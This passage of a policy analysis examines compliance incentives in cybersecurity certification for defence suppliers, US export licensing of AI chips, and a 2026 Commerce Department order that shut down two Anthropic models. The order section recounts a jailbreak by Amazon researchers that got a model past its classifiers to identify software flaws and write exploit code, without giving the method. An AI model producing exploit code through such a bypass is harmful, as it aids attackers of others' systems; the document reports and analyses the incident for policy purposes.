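- Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000. The government alleged that a laboratory had worked without antivirus software and that the university had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computer environment. Georgia Tech denied wrongdoing and said that the research had not needed these protections.

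The compliance condition, C ≤ pL, gives a rough idea of how much such penalties deter. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that meeting Level 2 can cost a small firm up to about $594,000. If a firm could save this amount by cheating and expected to pay $4.6 million if caught, it would comply only if the chance of getting caught were at least 13%. Tens of thousands of firms file scores and few have reached settlements, so the real chance is probably lower. A small firm may also have only one or two employees who know enough to report cheating, and the damages will be small if its contracts are.

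Outside assessments would make these lawsuits easier to win. The consultant's figure of −142 showed that MORSECORP knew its score was wrong, which is often the hardest thing to prove. But while assessments are voluntary, firms have a reason not to commission a frank one, because the report could become evidence against them. Compulsory assessments remove that choice. The Cyber AB thinks the record already shows that the False Claims Act can't make self-assessment work.

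### Does the cost drive small suppliers out?

Small businesses make up about three quarters of the department's suppliers. The SBA (2026) said that the cost of CMMC had led many of them to leave defence work or consider leaving. Three aerospace companies told Reuters reporters Lampert and Stone that each had a handful of suppliers that would not comply with the stricter requirements. These reports show that some firms are refusing, but not how many will leave or whether others could replace them.

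Firms with plenty of commercial customers are the most likely to leave. A machine shop that makes 5% of its sales to defence contractors loses little by refusing, so even a modest cost can exceed what access is worth to it. New suppliers must pay for secure systems and an assessment before they win their first contract, while established suppliers may already have both.

Supporters of CMMC reply that most of this cost is not new. According to CSIS, the Pentagon put the cost of a small firm's first third-party assessment at about $102,000, with about $31,000 for the assessor and the rest for preparation and staff time. That estimate leaves out the cost of installing the controls, because firms that handle the information have had to use them since 2017. If the full cost is $594,000, about $490,000 of it is for things other than the assessment, mostly security that the firm should already have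 had. A firm that cannot afford the total may never have installed the controls it had promised to use.

The reply is convincing for firms that hold sensitive drawings or software. Stealing a weapon design from a small supplier does as much damage as stealing it from a large company. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, also opposes loosening the standard. The Cyber AB adds that about 80% of assessment organisations are small businesses that met the same standard, but these are mostly cybersecurity specialists, so a machine shop would find the standard harder to meet.

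The argument is much less convincing for firms that don't hold sensitive information. CSIS found that large contractors increasingly demand Level 2 from these suppliers too, in case they need to share sensitive files later. These firms never promised to use the 110 controls, so nearly the whole cost is new. For a firm with $200,000 a year in defence sales, the assessment alone, at $102,000 spread over three years, would take 17% of those sales.

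The government could reduce these costs without returning to self-attestation. CSIS recommends offering loans or grants, and limiting how often large contractors demand Level 2 from suppliers that don't need it. The Cyber AB suggests letting small firms work inside a secure system run by the government or a large contractor instead of building their own. Either approach would shift some of the cost to those who benefit from keeping the information safe.

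It is also uncertain how much the assessments improve security. Davies objects that they check a firm at one moment and ignore the machines on its factory floor, which hackers can also attack. The Cyber AB, which otherwise defends the programme, agrees that much of the paperwork does little to reduce risk. A firm that makes a significant change to its network must pay for another full assessment, so it may put off an upgrade that would make it safer. The Cyber AB wants assessors to check only what has changed, and firms that monitor their systems continuously to face fewer assessments.

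## Export licences for AI chips

People who want governments to enforce AI safety rules most often propose doing it by controlling compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC manufactures nearly all of those in Taiwan, so a government with power over these companies can withhold something AI developers can't easily replace. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022. In return for access, it has demanded safeguards against smuggling, security at data centres, investment and a share of revenue, but it has not required buyers to test their AI models for dangerous abilities.

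### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. A licence for AI chips involves four steps:

1. The exporter checks the chip against BIS's control list. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each score about 15,800, far above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin.
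2. If the chip needs a licence for its destination, the exporter applies and names the buyer, the final user and the purpose.
3. BIS reviews the application with the Defense, State and Energy Departments. Depending on the destination, it may start from a presumption of denial or decide case by case.
4. BIS refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions.

The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because TSMC makes them with American technology. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

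The exporter, usually the maker of the chip or server, is the company BIS can punish most easily. But most conditions apply after the sale, when a foreign buyer or cloud operator has the chips. The exporter therefore collects promises from the buyer and passes them to BIS. A buyer that resells the chips without permission also breaks American law, even if it has no office in the United States. BIS may be unable to collect a fine from such a buyer, but it can stop the buyer from getting more chips.

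### The Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies from the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Britain, could mostly have bought chips for use in those countries without applying for a licence. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would still have been unable to get them. Everywhere else, the number of chips a company could get would have depended on which conditions it accepted.

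| Route for a buyer outside the allied group | Limit | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year | 1,700 H100s |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 | 50,000 H100s |
| Approved data-centre operator | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000 H100s, rising to 320,000 |

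By 2027, a single approved operator could have installed more than six times as many chips in a country as all the holders of ordinary licences there combined. In return, it had to accept security conditions. These included:

- following US government guidance on securing AI systems, and keeping records of who used them;
- storing the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training) on dedicated machines, and limiting how fast data could leave them;
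- tracking chips in transit and reporting theft or loss within 30 days;
- vetting staff, and excluding anyone who had worked for the government or armed forces of China or another embargoed country.

If an operator broke the conditions, BIS could withdraw its approved status in one country or worldwide. This design was sensible because an operator that needs new chips every year always has something left to lose. The threat was also more credible because BIS could punish a violation in one country without cutting off the whole company.

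The rule was never tested in practice. After protests from the industry and allied governments, BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026.

### Fifteen per cent of revenue

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, to stay within the limits on sales to China. In April 2025 BIS told the company in an is-informed letter that the H20 now needed a licence too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and supplies it couldn't use elsewhere, and its competitor AMD took a charge of about $800 million for a similar chip, the MI308. Both companies had invested under one set of terms before the government changed them, as in the hold-up problem.

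In August 2025 the two companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China in exchange for licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

Nvidia had strong reasons to accept. China, including Hong Kong, had brought it $17 billion in its previous financial year, 13% of its revenue. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put the potential Chinese market at $50 billion a year. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $30 to make. After paying the government $15, Nvidia would keep $55 on a newly made chip, or $85 on an H20 it had already built and written off. Nvidia would owe the payment only on chips it sold, so agreeing would cost it almost nothing if the sales never came.

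Huang also argued that giving up China would hurt the American technology industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Programmers who learn to use Nvidia's software tend to keep buying its chips, so losing a sale can also mean losing later ones.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 per cent of that is $7.5 million.

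### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell more powerful chips to China for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reports. Nvidia's chip was the H200, which has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

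The new policy took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would consider applications case by case if the exporter met these conditions:

| Condition | Who must meet it | What BIS relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's TPP is below 21,000 | Exporter | Tests of every shipment by an independent American laboratory, which may use samples |
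| China gets no more than half as much computing power from a chip model as American customers have received | Exporter | The exporter's sales figures |
| Sales to China don't delay American orders or take up factory capacity they need | Exporter | The exporter's certificate and data |
| The buyer secures its site and screens its customers | Chinese buyer | The buyer's description, sent by the exporter |
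| No military or weapons use, including over the internet | Buyer and its cloud customers | The exporter's confirmation |
| Models trained on rented chips go only to users named in the application, unless BIS agrees | Cloud operator and its customers | Checks by the exporter, through the buyer if necessary |

The exporter also had to list any cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places. Under the volume limit, Nvidia could sell 500,000 H200s to China only after delivering a million in the United States.

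The outside test covers the condition that is easiest to check. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export, but it can't determine who will use the chip in Shenzhen a year later. BIS depends mostly on what the Chinese buyer tells Nvidia about that. BIS promised to check the certificates routinely by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but the rule gave it no right to inspect a Chinese data centre.

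The government collects the 25% payment, which isn't in the rule, through an import tariff introduced at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier licensing policy covers only chips exported from the United States after testing there. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them to China.

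### How Beijing reduced the value of the licence

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. But the buyers also needed permission from the Chinese government, which wanted them to depend less on American technology. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, even though the US government had licensed more buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

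By August, China was issuing import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

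Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government collected about $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

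When two governments can each block a sale, the value of a licence from one depends on how much the other allows. Nvidia's sales were running at $2.4 billion a quarter, less than a fifth of Huang's figure of $50 billion a year. If Beijing allows a fifth of the sales, the gain from access (V − O) falls to about a fifth of its full value, and so does the highest cost Nvidia would accept for the licence. Nvidia's outside option was also better than it had been with the H20, because customers elsewhere use the H200 and TSMC can use scarce factory capacity to make newer chips for them instead.

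### The objection to charging for a licence

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo rather than the services they used. A payment of 15% of revenue looks very similar. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

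The government's best answer is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, but under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, consent doesn't always make a demand lawful. The objection looks strong, but Nvidia and AMD were the obvious companies to bring the case, and both preferred to make the sales. The 25% tariff is easier to defend because it applies to imports, which the government may tax. A challenger would have to argue that it is really an export tax because the chips enter the country only on their way to China.

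Charging for licences also creates a policy problem, because a payment doesn't make a dangerous export safer. The payment gives the government a reason to approve sales it would otherwise refuse, which makes its threat to refuse less credible. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nothing links that pressure to the payment, but the episode shows how hard it can be for an agency to refuse a deal the president has announced. Requiring safety testing would raise no money, so it would avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

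### Data centres in the Gulf

Trump announced large AI projects in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. The plan for Abu Dhabi was a campus of data centres that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Press reports described a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies operating there.

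The approvals that followed were much smaller. In September 2025 the Commerce Department let Microsoft send the Emirates chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In November it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Washington also wanted investment. The Emirates had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and press reports linked the first licences to Emirati plans for matching investments. The Gulf governments had money to offer, and they had far more reason than Beijing to accept the conditions because they wanted American chips and had no comparable industry of their own to protect.

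These deals came closest to mentioning AI safety. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies said they would follow laws on "responsible AI" as well as on trade and security. They made this commitment under an agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. They did not publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires any particular test of a model.

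The Emirates and Saudi Arabia still need licences for advanced chips in late 2026, so Washington can change its terms for each new shipment.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

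A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model. Data centres that work together count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

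Operators must investigate who owns their customers. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The rule exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American companies that operate there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

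The new rule puts much more of the burden on cloud operators than the H200 terms do. An operator in Malaysia may care little about an American fine, but it can't stay in business for long without new chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for AI, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. That is unusual for an export rule and may mean the White House didn't want to leave it to BIS.

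The law gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, and renting a computer over the internet doesn't easily fit any of these. BIS therefore attached the duty to the chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS direct power over remote access. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over BIS's claims about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal.

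### Finding out where the chips went

Smugglers have moved many AI chips into China despite the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with 140,000 as its central estimate.

On the day that Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. The scheme involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some of which workers had relabelled with the name of a fake company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. The prosecutors alleged that the group used dummy servers to fool auditors. American officials are also examining Megaspeed, which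 reportedly agreed deals with Nvidia for $12 billion of chips. Johnson reports that some of those chips may have ended up in China.

BIS has few people to look for smuggled chips. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region with some of the busiest smuggling routes. In China, American officials need the government's cooperation to visit a buyer. An inspector who gets in can count the servers on a given day, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that counting isn't enough.

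The chips could help show where they are. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can't be much more than 1,000 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow down the location further. A chip that should be in Singapore would fail this test if it were in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away.

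The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to check their location and would make exporters report suspected diversion. Nvidia has developed software that can check a chip's location, but customers choose whether to use it. The company opposes mandatory "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, because hackers could exploit them.

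Making location checks a condition of access would raise p, the chance of catching a smuggler, at little cost per chip. But a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, and BIS would then know only that the chip had stopped replying. Chinese buyers may also refuse chips that report their location to an American company. When China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it cited American calls for tracking.

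### AI safety, and compute inside the United States

None of the published conditions required a buyer to follow any AI safety practice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They concerned diversion, security, military use, supplies for American customers, investment and revenue. The reasoning behind the Diffusion Rule came closest, because BIS hoped that slowing the spread of the largest computing clusters would give developers time to find safety measures. But the rule's conditions protected models from theft, and an operator could have met all of them while training a dangerous, untested model. Making access to compute depend on safety practices is still only a proposal.

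Export licences also do not cover most of the compute that matters for such a proposal. The leading American developers do much of their training in the United States, where a company needs no export licence to buy and use chips. BIS addressed some domestic use in the Diffusion Rule, warning American cloud companies that if they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of certain foreign companies, the model might be exported illegally. BIS has withdrawn that warning too. Export law can restrict who receives an American developer's models, as Anthropic found in June 2026, but that power does not extend to the chips used to train them.

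President Biden used other powers at home. In October 2023 he invoked the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Companies didn't need permission for these runs, so the government was not withholding any compute. In January 2025 he ordered agencies that leased federal land for AI data centres to require evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. That order made access to compute depend partly on a safety practice, but only on federal land.

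Trump revoked the first order in January 2025 and the second that July. Without a new law, the government would probably have to attach safety conditions to something else that an American developer needs, such as federal land or a government contract.

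## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended its export powers from chips to AI models. It barred foreigners from using two new models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic added a safeguard and promised the government more access to future models. This is the clearest case of a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability) accepting safety conditions to regain its market.

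### From release to shutdown in three days

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The framework would cover models with strong hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

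Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had much stricter safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic expected the classifiers to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions.

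At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS had used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, these letters are private, usually concern particular buyers, and often come before a public rule. Lutnick's letter was far broader, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees at its own US offices. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

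Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. This gave the government much more leverage than the letter alone would have. If Anthropic could have verified nationality, it could have kept its American customers while it negotiated, which would have given it a much better outside option.

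Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The organisations included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

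### How serious was the bypass?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, given by David Sacks, who had by then left his post as a White House adviser. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He called the danger grave and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes the refusal more mildly, stating that Commerce acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix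 the jailbreak and disable access. It adds that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had reportedly bypassed the safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. It later reported that its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws when tested. It also reported that every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

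Anthropic's evidence is better than the government's, because Anthropic named the models and what they could do, while officials published no technical findings. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and badly wanted its product back. The comparison also doesn't show how much more a skilled attacker could have got from Fable 5 with the same method, even if a weak model can reproduce what the Amazon researchers got. Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, and that by 30 June nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

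In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, the tests give little support for an emergency order. But Anthropic is the public source for that judgment, and strong safeguards can still have a gap.

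The two sides also disagreed about how much risk justifies a recall. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. But officials knew of a weakness in a powerful model that the public had been using for three days. Neither the executive order nor any industry standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should act.

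### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments: Anthropic would detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. Anthropic said its list combined existing work with new proposals but did not label every item, so this table's division between the two is partly an inference.

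| Undertaking | What Anthropic already did | What it added | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported behaviour | Ran classifiers on Fable 5 from its launch | A new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards |
| Give the government early access | Worked with it on testing before release for nearly two years | Expanded access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers | Officials know what access they receive |
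| Report problems quickly | Monitored use of its models and published reports on threats | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and reports before publication | Little, if only Anthropic knows of the problem |
| Support joint research | Collaborated on evaluations | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of compute | Officials know what they receive, but Anthropic gave no amounts |

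Anthropic also agreed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard and to join the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump created in the 2 June order.

Only the classifier was finished when the government lifted the controls. The 99% figure is Anthropic's and covers a single jailbreak method, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists others. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so the condition also burdens customers.

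Several of the promises leave Anthropic room for judgment. It will provide early access to models that "materially advance" the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and will report "significant" jailbreaks. Anthropic will usually be the first to decide which models and jailbreaks qualify. xAI had similar freedom when it decided that its own limit on lying did not apply to a coding model. Unlike xAI, Anthropic can lose access if officials think it has read its promises too narrowly.

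Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the government has not disclosed the specific terms, and that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it was not neutral, but the objection is sound.

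Such broad discretion can weaken the incentive to comply. In the invented example from the first section, access was worth $3 billion more to the firm than its outside option. Suppose the government would withdraw access 60% of the time after catching a violation, but also 20% of the time from a firm that had kept every promise. Getting caught then raises the risk of losing access by only 40 percentage points. The loss that deters cheating, L, is therefore $1.2 billion, down from $1.8 billion if compliant firms never lost access. A government that wants firms to obey its conditions must also assure them that they will keep access if they comply.

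### Why Anthropic agreed after first refusing

If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic turned down an informal request and then within three weeks accepted a longer list of duties. The acceptance condition, C ≤ q(V − O) + D, helps explain the change. Before 12 June the government had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model, so Anthropic could reasonably have thought the chance of losing access, q, was small. After the letter, the loss was certain until the two sides reached a deal, and each day offline added to the cost of delay, D.

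The delay also came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and which investors had valued at $965 billion in May (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Few people would want to buy shares in a company whose best products the government might switch off again.

Complying was probably a small burden by comparison. Anthropic already tested models with the government, and days before the letter its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. He wanted such decisions to rely on third-party assessments, with protections against political favouritism. Complying caused customers some inconvenience and used staff time and an unknown amount of compute. The episode therefore shows that the government could make a developer expand work it already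 supported. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a condition it strongly opposed, such as delaying a profitable model for a year.

### OpenAI's limited release

At the government's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a "small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. It described the restriction as a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process for future releases.

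The Anthropic letter may have made this request harder to refuse. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the voluntary process. The government had made its threat more credible to other developers by acting against one. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since the executive order had already proposed that developers and officials choose early users together.

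Trump's statement that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing was still technically correct, because Commerce relied on a separate law. But if a company expects to receive an is-informed letter should it decline, it has less choice than the word "voluntary" implies.

### Is using a model abroad an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown considers the use of that regulation for a worldwide ban unprecedented. The risk it addresses also seems to give little reason to stop civilians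 in countries such as Canada from using Fable 5.

The law applies to exports, which include sending controlled technology abroad and, in some cases, "releasing" it to a foreigner in the United States. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. The House passed its remote-access bill to bring such access under the law.

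The government could argue that a model's answers reveal its technology, because a rival can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Its rules on releases to foreigners in the United States also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

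Rozenshtein takes the government's case more seriously. A model's weights fit the definition of technology well, and an answer might also count if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem. Dangerous answers would justify cutting off every foreign user only if the safeguards could not block them, and the two sides disputed whether they could. The government therefore has a fairly strong legal case for controlling the weights, but its case for banning all foreign use looks doubtful.

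BIS also acted without the usual review. Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need approval from the other departments that review licence applications. The main advantage of this procedure is speed in a real emergency, but fewer people have a chance to notice if the evidence is thin or the order too broad.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued, asking a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order and arguing in part that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the government's theory.

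Anthropic had more at stake than Legion but chose to negotiate, as Nvidia and AMD had over their chip licences. A company that needs its market back within weeks gains little from a court judgment that might take months, and it will have to deal with the same officials again at its next release. The government can therefore keep using a doubtful power as long as the companies it targets settle.

### The charge of retaliation

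Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some critics saw the export order as further punishment. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to blacklist the company.

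The administration denied that politics had driven the decision. Sacks called the order a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to act, and Kessler said it was based on an assessment of risk. The request to OpenAI partly supports them, because it suggests that officials were worried about models' hacking abilities in general. Commerce also withdrew the controls quickly, which would be odd if the aim had been to ruin Anthropic. But officials ordered Anthropic to stop a release after only asking OpenAI to limit one, and Hegseth's comment shows that part of the government was glad to see Anthropic suffer.

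Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that personality clashes also made the dispute worse and that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, helped repair relations through talks with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick addressed the letter lifting the controls to Brown instead of Amodei. At a meeting of G20 ministers in September, Brown praised a post by Trump about the benefits of data centres.

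None of this proves a political motive, and officials may have both disliked Anthropic and feared its model. But a developer that suspects one has reason to put effort into pleasing officials rather than into safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the administration's approach as volatile and argues that it undermines AI safety worldwide.

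### Has Anthropic kept its promises?

Anthropic soon acted on its promise to develop an industry standard. After Fable 5 returned, it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4 and opened a programme for security researchers to report them. The programme could raise p, the chance that someone finds a weakness, although the reports go to Anthropic first.

A jailbreak's rating depends on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. If it adds nothing to what an attacker can already do with other tools, it rates zero regardless of its other scores. Anthropic says other available models could do everything the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, so the jailbreak that led to the shutdown would probably rate zero. The government might reasonably want someone other than the developer to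 make that judgment.

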